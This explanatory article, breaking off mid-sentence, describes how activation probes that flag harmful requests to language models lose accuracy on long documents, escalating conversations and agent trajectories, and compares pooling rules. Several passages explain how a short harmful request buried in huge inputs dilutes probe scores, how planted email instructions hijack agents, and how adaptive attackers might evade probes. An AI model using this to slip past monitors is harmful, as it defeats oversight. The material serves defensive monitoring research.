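# How harmfulness probes perform on long documents, conversations and agent tasks

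## What a harmfulness probe reads and which inputs it meets in use

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that estimates, from a large language model's internal state, whether the text the model is processing is harmful. Companies that offer language models to the public use such classifiers to catch people who want help with, for instance, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also train the models to refuse these requests, but refusal training fails often enough that developers add a monitor, a separate system that inspects traffic and raises an alarm. The monitor can itself be a language model, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that a monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving a request. A probe avoids most of this cost because it applies a short formula to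 numbers the guarded model has already computed.

Developers usually fit a harmfulness probe on short, single prompts. In use, its inputs include codebases of up to a million tokens, conversations that drift towards something dangerous, and records of software agents at work. Good accuracy on short prompts is a poor guide to accuracy on these inputs.

### From a prompt to a flag

The DeepMind paper gives "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of a short attack request. (SQL injection means smuggling commands into a website's database.) The language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each of the eight words here as one token. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of typically several thousand numbers) for every token, called the token's activation.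 The activation carries information about the preceding tokens as well as the token itself, so "attack" has a different activation here than it would in a sentence about chess.

Most probes use the activations of one layer, often one near the middle. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers on held-out portions of their data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. A middle layer is a sensible default, but using more layers can work better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of all layers into one vector and missed fewer attacks than with any smaller selection of layers they tried.

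For the token at position j, with activation x_j, a linear probe computes a token score:

score_j = w · x_j + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each entry of the activation x_j, and b is a single number. The dot product w · x_j multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, so it is large when the activation points in the direction that training associated with harm.

Suppose the eight token scores are −1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4 (invented numbers, with the high ones on "SQL", "injection" and "attack"). A pooling rule combines them into one score. The simplest rule takes the average, which here is 1.0, and a probe that uses it is called a mean-pooled probe. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), then maps the pooled score to a value between 0 and 1, in this case 0.73. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags the prompt. How the system responds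 to a flag is a separate decision. It might refuse the request or pass it to a slower and better classifier.

Three tokens out of eight were enough to carry the average. With a few thousand neutral tokens around them they would not be.

### Training, and why running a probe costs so little

The developer finds w and b from prompts with known labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For each prompt the cross-entropy loss compares the label y with the probe's output p:

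loss = −y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The SQL prompt, with p = 0.73, has a loss of 0.31 if its label is "harmful" and 1.31 if its label is "harmless". An optimiser adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the total loss over the training set, while the language model stays unchanged.

The labels apply to whole prompts and don't mark which tokens made a prompt harmful, so the probe has to learn this from many examples, and the choice of examples matters a good deal. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information on building bioweapons and half were harmless, and some were rewritten into ciphers, other languages or known jailbreak templates (wordings that get around a model's refusals). McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their data, found that the first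 drafts relied on words that gave away the label, and removed the examples that such words dominated. This did not fully solve the problem. Their finished probe still flagged a text in which someone had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

Training prompts are short largely for practical reasons. Each token contributes a vector of thousands of numbers, so a set of million-token prompts produces more activations than fit in the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues also found that training on such prompts raised the training cost more than tenfold.

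Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, some twenty thousand times as many. Copying the activations out of the running model also takes time, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The delay was too small to detect for a single request and was 0.067% for a batch of eight. These figures assume that whoever runs the monitor also runs the model. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface normally has no access to its activations, so cannot probe them.

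### Measuring the errors

Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless prompts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four harmful prompts, a false negative rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the probe then misses two harmful prompts, which raises the false negative rate to 50%.

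The harmless prompt at 0.7 is probably a hard negative, a harmless input that closely resembles a harmful one. The DeepMind data include, for example, a request to explain how attackers exploited a software flaw to breach the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Students and security staff often ask such questions, using the same vocabulary as an attacker.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A probe that assigned scores at random would get 0.5 on average.

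AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can make them look much better than they would be in use. Almost all traffic on a public service is harmless, so even a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 mistaken flags in every million harmless requests. Operators therefore need probes that work at very low false positive rates, while AUROC averages performance over all rates. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but at a false positive rate of 1% their best probe caught only 43% of the cases it was meant to catch. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison caught 55%, so the difficulty is not limited to probes. In the study of bioweapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by computing the area only for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the lower rates.

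Kramár and colleagues instead combine the error rates into one weighted figure. A false alarm on ordinary traffic gets a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. These weights are defensible for a consumer product, where nearly every user is innocent, but a probe can miss most attacks of one kind and still have a low overall error. The separate error rates for each type of input are therefore more informative. They also chose their thresholds using only short prompts, so any shift in scores on longer inputs directly affects the error rates.

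### Three inputs unlike the training prompts

The long attack prompts in the DeepMind data average more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit, while the short ones have fewer than 10,000. To build the long prompts, the researchers surrounded a harmful request with public code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. A 50-token request makes up about 0.006% of such an input. The user wrote the request, but other people wrote nearly all the rest, and most of it has nothing to do with harm. The researchers also surrounded harmless coding questions with repositories, because each additional token gives the probe another chance to produce a stray high score.

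Length is a smaller problem in a conversation that escalates. The language model has written much of the text, and the harm may be in the last turn or in the combination of turns. DeepMind's synthetic attack conversations begin with benign or ambiguous questions about security and become openly malicious over several turns. A matching set of hard negatives develops in a similar way without becoming malicious. Kramár and colleagues included some conversations of both types in the training data, but kept the long prompts for testing.

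A probe that scores an exchange while the model is still answering may have to score text before anything harmful appears. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe works this way, describe two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. The label covers the whole exchange, so the opening counts as harmful in one training example and harmless in the other. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the harmless opening.

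An **agent trajectory** is the full record of a task done by an agent, a language model that can call tools, for example to search files, send email or make payments. The record includes instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, and it grows with every step. The developer writes the system instructions and tool descriptions, the user writes the task, and the model writes the calls, but the results can contain text from anyone who has sent the user an email. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, simulates office, banking, travel and team-chat accounts and places an attacker's text where such outside text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email or the contents of a file, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

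A trajectory can be harmful even if no single message in it looks harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, and this is unsafe only because the user had authorised a review rather than a payment. A probe that has learned to recognise dangerous requests has very little to detect here. If the system also scores the trajectory again at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm grows over the task.

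### What counts as a positive

Two probes can both carry the name "safety probe" and detect different things, depending on which inputs their builders labelled 1.

A *harmful request* asks for help that the developer does not want the model to give. In practice the label is narrower. DeepMind's main experiments cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic's cover biological and other mass-casualty weapons. The label in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also covers the model's answer, whereas the DeepMind probes score only the input.

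McKenzie and colleagues define a *high-stakes situation* as one in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice qualifies, even if nobody in the conversation has bad intentions. Flagging a worried patient's question is therefore correct for a high-stakes probe but a false positive for a probe meant to detect harmful requests.

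An *injected instruction* comes from a third party. In direct prompt injection, the malicious instruction appears in the user's own prompt, while in indirect prompt injection it appears in an outside source that the system reads, such as a web page. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work. In the indirect case, the user is the victim. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, further distinguishes exposure, where an attacker's instruction is present in what the agent has read, from commitment, where the agent goes on to choose the unsafe action itself. Agents often ignore planted instructions, so exposure regularly occurs without commitment.

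The following invented cases show how the labels diverge.

| Case | Harmful request | High stakes | Exposure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for working ransomware | yes | yes | no | no |
| A user asks whether to stop taking a heart drug | no | yes | no | no |
| An agent reads an email with a planted order to forward the inbox, and ignores it | no | arguable | yes | no |
| The agent reads the same email and forwards the inbox | no | yes | yes | yes |

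The evidence so far suggests that these labels do not all track one underlying sense of danger inside the model, so a probe for one may not work for the rest. Jiao and Anderson estimated one direction in activation space for harmful content and another for unsafe tool use. The two were nearly at right angles, and each ranked its own cases better than the other's. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, argue that a probe can separate attacked from clean inputs almost perfectly without detecting malicious content, because the two sets may differ in more superficial ways. Their labels also record only whether an injection is present, not whether it succeeded. Gao audits probes for four targets (high-stakes input, a coming refusal, execution of an injected instruction, and failure of a web task) and declines to pool the results. A method that reaches an AUROC of 0.95 for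 spotting medical questions may still be poor at catching an agent about to forward someone's inbox.

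## How averaging hides a harmful passage in a long input

A mean-pooled probe gives every token the same weight. This works well on inputs of ordinary length. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for their high-stakes probes, and the plain mean and two weighted averages did better than the maximum or the last token's score. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on everything in it, while the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on models that make forecasts, gives the related reason that pooling recovers information no single activation retains.

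Averaging also simplifies training. For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so a developer can store one vector per prompt instead of one per token. Cunningham and colleagues trained their mean-pooled probes on bioweapons prompts this way.

These advantages depend on the harmful part making up a fair share of the input.

### The arithmetic of a plain average

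Take an invented example. A harmful passage has 50 tokens, and the probe gives each of them a score of +8. Every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. For an input of n tokens:

mean score = (50 × 8 − (n − 50)) / n = 450/n − 1

When the input is 100 tokens long, the mean is 3.5 and the probe flags it easily. At 450 tokens, where the passage makes up one ninth of the text, the mean is 0. At 1,000 tokens it is −0.55, and at 100,000 it is −0.9955, almost the same as for an input with no harmful passage.

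The token scores are as good in a 100,000-token input as in a 100-token one. The error comes entirely from averaging them, so a more confident probe helps very little. If the harmful tokens scored +16 instead of +8, the mean would still fall to 0 once the input reached 850 tokens.

### Learned weights postpone the failure

An attention probe replaces the equal weights with learned ones. From each token's activation it computes a value, which plays the part of the token score, and an attention logit, which determines how much the token counts. The softmax function turns the logits a_1, …, a_n into weights that add up to 1:

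weight_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_n))

The final score is the weighted average of the values. (Kramár and colleagues use several such heads and add up their results.)

Suppose that, in the same example, each harmful token has an attention logit 6 higher than the rest. Since e^6 is about 403, one harmful token now counts as much as 403 ordinary ones, and the whole passage has the weight

W = 50e^6 / (50e^6 + n − 50)

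The final score is 8W − (1 − W), or 9W − 1, where W is the passage's share of the total weight, so W must still be at least one ninth for the probe to flag the input. At 10,000 tokens W is 0.67, well above that threshold, and at 100,000 it is 0.17, just enough to flag the input. Beyond roughly 161,000 tokens the probe misses the passage, and at a million W is 0.02.

Learned weights therefore raise the length at which the probe fails from 450 tokens to 161,000, but they don't remove the failure. Each further point of logit gap multiplies the length the probe can handle by e, about 2.7, so a gap of 7.8 would be enough for a million tokens. A gap that large is not implausible, but training on short prompts does little to produce it, because at 500 tokens a gap of 6 already gives the passage 98% of the weight and widening it would barely reduce the training loss. Consistent with this, Kramár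 and colleagues found that an attention probe can cope with long inputs if they train it on long inputs.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the gap between the highest and lowest logits never exceeds δ, no single weight over n tokens can exceed e^δ/n, so every weight approaches zero as tokens are added. They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head concentrated its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but spread it more evenly each time they doubled the set size.

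Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models and found average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8 across the models' own attention heads. These heads belong to the language model and not to a probe, so the measurements only show that a gap of 6 is plausible. Larger gaps are possible too, since the widest spread in the larger model was above 32.

*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) reports measuring a decline of the same form in a network component that uses a softmax to divide spare capacity among tokens. The relevant tokens received 99% of that capacity when the input was 128 tokens long, 67% at 8,192 tokens and 7% at 262,144. Over the same lengths, the network's accuracy on its task fell from 98% to 84% and then to below 4%.

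### Dilution in models that read the whole text

Replacing the probe with a language model does not necessarily avoid the problem, because language models also use softmax attention. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful samples in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guardrails caught 76% of the harmful samples at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. The drop varied widely between models. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%.

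Longer inputs in this test were also more diluted, so Chen and colleagues added a control that repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole input. Detection in the control fell from 85% to 68%, so length alone reduces detection, but dilution accounts for most of the loss. In six of the models, they also measured attention to the harmful sample from the final token, where the model makes its decision. This attention fell by a factor of three to five over the full range of lengths. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar decline when language models had to pick out a fixed number of harmful sentences from a growing number of harmless ones.

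The control result suggests that the invented example is optimistic for probes. The example assumes that a harmful token scores +8 however much text precedes it. If the guarded model processes a request differently after half a million tokens of code, the token scores may get worse even before the pooling rule combines them.

### A maximum and its stray tokens

A developer can sharpen the attention weights directly by dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1, which widens every gap between them. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest logit gets all the weight. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) notes that sharper attention is more sensitive to noise in the logits and can concentrate on a distractor.

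The simplest rule of this kind takes the maximum token score in the input as the final score. In the example, this is +8 however long the input is. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe uses maxima for this reason.

However, the same rule gives every harmless token a chance to raise an alarm. Let p be the probability that a harmless token scores above the threshold. If the tokens are independent, the probability that at least one of n does so is

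1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a probe flags an input if any single token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The probe would then wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens, 1% of those with 10,000, and 59% of those with 900,000, which is about the length of the long inputs in the DeepMind data. A developer who tested this probe only on short prompts would measure a very low false positive rate, but the probe would flag more than half of harmless codebases of that length.

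The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. To get back to a 1% false positive rate at 900,000 tokens, p has to fall to about one in 90 million. How far the threshold must rise to achieve this depends on how quickly high scores become rare. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which looks for damaged layers in a language model by taking the highest of many layer scores, derives a sufficient threshold for scores whose extremes are as rare as those of a normal distribution. For n scores and a false positive rate α, the threshold is √(2 ln(n/α)) standard deviations above the mean. Applied to tokens, with α at 1%, the formula gives 4.8 standard deviations for 1,000 tokens and about 6 for 900,000. If harmless scores in the example varied around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of about +5 would be enough, and the harmful tokens at +8 would still exceed it.

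Real text is probably harder to classify, because a large codebase can contain a security test or a comment describing an exploit, with tokens that score as high as those of an actual attack. A threshold cannot separate these harmless passages, called hard negatives, from attacks with the same scores.

Splitting a long input into pieces and flagging it if any piece looks harmful also takes a maximum, but over pieces instead of tokens. When Chen and colleagues did this with 256-word pieces, six guardrails' average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 40 to 78 on the longest inputs. However, they had first removed from the Wikipedia filler every chunk that any of several guardrails marked as unsafe, so false alarms were rarer than they would be in unfiltered text. Splitting also helped when the filler was real chats, code or Chinese text, though it helped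 least with code.

### Why neighbouring tokens are not independent

The 59% figure treats each token as an independent draw, but tokens in a text are related. A paragraph about explosives stays on that topic for many tokens, and the model's activations reflect this. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar activations are at different distances within a text, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Pythia families. They split the activations into features, components that often correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern, and found that many features stay active over runs of consecutive tokens. These runs tend to be longer in deeper layers. Removing a persistent feature reduced the similarity within its run by 3% to 13%, while removing a feature that was active but did not persist reduced it by less than 1%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*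 (2026) also found traces of features in the activations after the tokens that had triggered them.

Neither study looked at harmfulness scores. But if a linear probe relies on features that persist, its token scores will persist too.

Taking the maximum score produces fewer false alarms when stray high scores cluster. Suppose that they come in runs of ten. The rate of one in a million per token then produces only a tenth as many separate incidents, and the chance of a false alarm at 900,000 tokens falls from 59% to about 9%. That chance still grows with length, and would return to 59% at nine million tokens. The false alarms would probably also be concentrated among certain users, since a security company's code would trigger stray runs much more often than a recipe collection.

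Averaging token scores cancels random variation, but it cancels less when the scores are correlated. Ten tokens whose scores rise and fall together cancel no more than one token does. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, expresses this with an effective-sample-size ratio ρ between 0 and 1. If single token scores have a standard deviation of σ, their mean over n tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√(ρn). With ρ at 0.1, averaging over 100,000 tokens reduces noise only as much as averaging over 10,000 independent tokens would.

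### Signal, noise and the choice of a pooling rule

Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mean-pooled probes do worse on long inputs because the dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the text, so its signal is "drowned by noise". In their tests, the mean-pooled probe did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, which takes about 0.6% as much compute to run as the largest.

The invented example has had no noise so far, since every harmless token scored exactly −1. The mean failed only because the threshold stayed at 0, and a threshold of −0.999 would have caught the passage at 100,000 tokens. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that resetting the threshold also worked on real scores. When harmless sentences were appended to harmful prompts, the mean score fell and then leveled off, still well above the scores of ordinary harmless prompts. With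 the threshold reset to a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught every prompt tested, with up to 256 added sentences. However, the score levels off at the average of the added text, so a harmless prompt with the same padding might rise to a similar level. A lower threshold is useful only if long harmless inputs stay below it.

Noise limits this remedy. Suppose the token scores in the example have a standard deviation of 2 and ρ is 0.1. The passage raises the mean by 450/n, while the mean varies between texts with a standard deviation of 2/√(0.1n). At 1,000 tokens, the passage adds 0.45 and the noise is 0.2. A threshold of 0 misses the passage, but the AUROC is about 0.94, so a better threshold would catch most such inputs. At 100,000 tokens, the passage adds 0.0045 and the noise is 0.02. The AUROC is then about 0.56, and no threshold can help much. The passage gets harder to detect as the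 text grows because the signal shrinks as 1/n and the noise only as 1/√n. Harmless documents also differ in their average scores because of their subject matter, and this variation does not shrink with length.

A developer can avoid dilution by giving more weight to high-scoring tokens, but these include harmless tokens that score high by accident. The table applies four pooling rules to the original example, with its threshold of 0 and no noise. The last column replaces the harmful passage with a single harmless token that scores +8 and gets the same weight as a harmful token would. The third rule uses the token scores as attention logits, so the logit gap is 9.

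| Pooling rule | Length at which the probe starts to miss the 50-token passage | Length up to which one stray token triggers a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 450 | 9 |
| Attention, logit gap of 6 | about 161,000 | about 3,200 |
| Softmax of the token scores | about 3.2 million | about 65,000 |
| Maximum | never | any length |

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* recommends a rule of the third type and describes it as "dilution-invariant by construction". Strictly, the result of Veličković and colleagues rules that out, although 3.2 million tokens is more than Gemini accepts. The change in the last column is less welcome. In the first three rows, the two lengths differ by a factor of about 50, the number of tokens in the passage, and sharper weights increase both together. A pooling rule based only on how high the scores are must either miss short passages in long inputs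 or react to stray tokens.

Using the position of the scores partly solves this problem. The 50 harmful tokens are next to each other, so averaging over a short stretch keeps their score high while lowering that of a lone stray token. EMA and rolling-means probes do this before taking a maximum. Stray high scores also tend to come in runs, so the benefit depends on harmless runs being shorter or weaker than harmful passages.

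## Pooling rules that keep a short harmful passage visible

Most pooling rules designed to counter dilution score single tokens or short stretches of text and keep the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere in the input cannot lower it.

In the invented example, harmful tokens score +8, all others score −1 and the threshold is 0. These rules all flag the 50-token passage, however long the document is. Their results differ much more on a harmless document in which one stray token scores +8.

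### The EMA probe

In their 2025 study of bioweapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the token scores with an exponential moving average (EMA), which mixes each new score with the average so far:

EMA_j = α · score_j + (1 − α) · EMA_(j−1), starting from EMA_0 = 0

The final score is the highest exponential moving average (EMA) at any position. The smoothing factor α is 0.5, which worked best in preliminary experiments, so the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

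In the harmless document, the EMA settles at −1 until the stray token raises it to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5. Over the next three tokens it falls to 1.25, 0.125 and −0.44. The final score is the peak, 3.5, so the probe raises a false alarm. The EMA would stay below the threshold only if α were less than one ninth. If token scores are independent, an EMA with α at 0.5 reduces noise only as much as averaging three tokens.

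Cunningham and colleagues train an ordinary mean-pooled probe without the EMA, then apply its weights to each token. This takes little compute, but single activations vary far more than averages do. To avoid numerical problems, they needed a penalty on large weights with a strength of 10,000, compared with 100 for probes trained on a single token's activation. Training on averages also does little to penalize an occasional extreme token score, because the average hides it.

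Kramár and colleagues use the same α but average the raw token scores, whereas the 2025 Anthropic study first passes each score through the sigmoid function. The sigmoid turns −1 into 0.27 and +8 into almost exactly 1. One stray token then raises the EMA to 0.63, two in a row to 0.82 and three to 0.91. At a threshold of 0.7, no single token in this document could cause a false alarm, however high its score. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a stray token at +20 would produce an EMA of 9.5. The drawback of the sigmoid is that it removes most of the difference between a fairly confident score of +4 and a very confident one of +12.

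### Rolling means and the width of the window

A rolling-means probe averages the scores in every window of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

final score = max over i of (score_i + … + score_(i+w−1)) / w

With a window of 10, the stray token gives an average of (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1, so the probe correctly doesn't flag the text, but only by a small margin. Two stray tokens in the same window would raise the average to +0.8 and cause a false flag, as would a single token above +9. A window of 40 lowers the stray token's average to about −0.8, but the probe then needs five harmful tokens in the same window instead of two.

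The signal is clearest when the window width, w, equals the length of the harmful passage, k tokens. A shorter window can fit entirely inside the passage and average +8, so widening it reduces noise without lowering that average. A longer window always includes ordinary tokens, so the passage raises its average by only 9k/w. As the window widens, that increase shrinks faster than independent noise, which falls as 1/√w.

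In real requests, many words are ordinary and score low. In "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", probably only the last few words would score high, so a window as long as the typical request would be too wide.

### McKenzie and colleagues' comparison on high-stakes inputs

McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced the rolling-means rule to activation probing, compared six pooling rules and used 40-token windows for the rolling means. The two weighted averages that did well were an attention probe and a softmax probe. The researchers trained each version three times on synthetic prompts and tested it on outside data, including medical dialogues and records of tool use.

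The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the final test sets. Both were only a little better than the plain mean, which did best when there were few training examples. The two rules that take a maximum came close to these two probes only on a set of medical texts, perhaps because a few specific words determine the stakes there.

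This ranking says little about long documents, since none of the inputs exceeded 4,000 tokens. The successful softmax probe also stays fairly close to a plain average. It weights each token by its own score, after dividing the scores by a temperature φ:

final score = Σ_j weight_j · score_j, with weight_j = e^(score_j/φ) / Σ_i e^(score_i/φ)

McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5. In the invented example, a token scoring +8 would count about six times as much as one scoring −1, because e^(9/5) is about 6. The probe would start to miss the 50-token passage at about 2,500 tokens, compared with 450 for the mean, which is adequate for most chats but not for a codebase.

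Some dilution appeared even in short prompts. The probe's score fell when the researchers put a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people in the street. Learned attention can also suppress correct signals as well as stray ones. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high value in the attention probe, but the harmless-sounding words "research" and "purposes" received more attention, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

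### Suffix probes and the 2025 Anthropic study

Another way to combine information from the whole input is to let the language model do it. For a suffix probe, Cunningham and colleagues append a question to the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains information that could enable biological harm. The question warns that the content may be buried in other text, disguised as fiction or written in code words, such as "cake recipe" for anthrax. The suffix ends partway through an answer, with the words "The dialog was", and the probe scores only the activation of the last token, x_T:

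final score = w · x_T + b

The model's attention layers have already carried information from earlier tokens to this position, and the question makes them more likely to carry the relevant part. McKenzie and colleagues used their last-token probe without such a question, which may explain some of its poor results.

A suffix probe has no token scores to pool, so we can't predict its result in the stray-token example. It still depends on how well the model's attention picks out a short passage. In Chen and colleagues' guardrail models, attention to such a passage fell as the surrounding text grew, and the same drop could weaken a suffix probe.

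The 2025 study compared the mean, EMA and suffix probes, all trained on the 70,000 synthetic prompts described earlier. About 4,000 prompts in the harmful test set came from a fixed list of dangerous questions, rewritten with jailbreak templates and other transformations, some of which were not used in training. Another 2,500 were prompts that had drawn a harmful response when red-teamers, people hired to attack the model, used them. The harmless set included many prompts that look dangerous, so the false positive rates were probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

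The measure was log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% takes up half of its horizontal axis, compared with 0.9% in ordinary AUROC. A probe that works only at high false positive rates therefore scores poorly.

The EMA and suffix probes did about equally well, and both did much better than the mean-pooled probe. Their performance fell between that of separate classifiers that use roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues trained the EMA and mean-pooled probes in the same way, so the gap between them comes from how they combine the tokens. The study doesn't break down results by prompt length, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from long prompts.

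The EMA probe also uses less compute than the suffix probe. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the EMA probe adds 0.1% to the guarded model's compute and the suffix probe adds 3%, though they call these figures illustrative because the model's design is confidential. The suffix can also delay the start of the answer, since the guarded model has to process more text.

The study's main weakness is that nobody attacked the probes directly. The red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models protected by other classifiers, while the probes ran on a Claude 3 model. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt to the defence in place, might find probes easier to evade than separate classifiers, because a prompt that manipulates the guarded model also changes the activations the probe uses. Cunningham and colleagues say that testing against adaptive attacks would be necessary before deployment.

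### Which part of the suffix helps

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether the wording of a suffix matters. They work at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They used three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) and 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat. They left each test dataset out of the probe's training data.

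One suffix told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the meaningless labels A and B. Control suffixes asked the model to read carefully or added an unrelated fact about the ocean. The table shows how much each suffix changed the AUROC of a probe on the last token compared with no suffix, in points out of 100.

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
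|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless A/B labels improved the ranking of inputs about as much as the named categories did. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify the input makes its activations easier to separate, whatever the categories are. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the named categories helped more on two of the three models. On Llama, they raised the share of malicious inputs caught by about 20 percentage points, while the A/B labels lowered it by 8. On Gemma, the named categories raised it by 24 points and the A/B labels by 18. On Qwen, both raised it by about 4. Detection rates at a single strict threshold vary a lot, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than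 its size.

Adding a suffix also improved most probes that pool over all tokens, including attention probes and a version of MultiMax. The classification request seems less important for these probes. On one layer of Gemma, almost any appended text improved the version of MultiMax by about the same amount. Its AUROC was 90.8 without a suffix, 95.4 with the malicious/benign suffix and 95.3 with the fact about the ocean.

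The suffix doesn't have to alter the model's answer. The operator can save the model's state at the end of the prompt, process the suffix, read the probe and return to the saved state. The main suffix has only 29 tokens, so the extra computation is small. However, all the test inputs were chat-style prompts. David and Fomin conjecture that the method extends to conversations with several turns, tool records or code, and their results don't show whether a suffix helps with a request buried in a long document.

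### MultiMax

Kramár and colleagues start several of their probes with a small neural network, which turns each activation x_j into a shorter vector y_j. The network has two layers of 100 units. In a MultiMax probe, each head h then has its own weight vector v_h and keeps the highest score it finds:

final score = Σ_h max over j of (v_h · y_j)

With one head, the stray token at +8 gives a final score of +8, so the false alarm is as strong as the alarm for a real harmful passage. More heads can offset it. If ten heads score the document and only one responds to the stray token, the other nine contribute −9 in total, and the final score is 8 − 9 = −1, which is below the threshold.

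Each head in a MultiMax probe searches the whole document separately. In a large codebase, one head may respond to a word in the first file and another to a number in the last, and the probe adds these unrelated maxima together. More heads and longer inputs make this more likely. In the Gemini tests, a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged far more long harmless prompts than the standard version.

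Kramár and colleagues trained some versions with the maximum and others with attention weights, which they replaced with the maximum only for use. Training with the maximum updates each head based on only one token per prompt, whereas attention weights let every token contribute. Switching to the maximum after training has the same drawback as the EMA probe's switch, because training does not directly penalise the isolated maxima that determine the score in use. Probes with MultiMax pooling also varied much more between training runs than the others.

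### Attention inside a short window

The rolling-means attention probe combines a sliding window with learned weights. For each head, with attention logits a_j and values v_j, it computes a weighted average over the ten tokens ending at position t:

window score_t = Σ_j e^(a_j) · v_j / Σ_j e^(a_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

Each head keeps its highest window score, and the probe adds up the scores from its ten heads. The weights in each window add up to 1, so text outside the window cannot dilute that window's score. Kramár and colleagues trained the probe with these windows on short prompts and also tested a variant that switches to MultiMax after training.

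For one head with equal attention logits, the stray token again gives −0.1. If its logit is 6 higher than its neighbours', it counts as much as 403 ordinary tokens:

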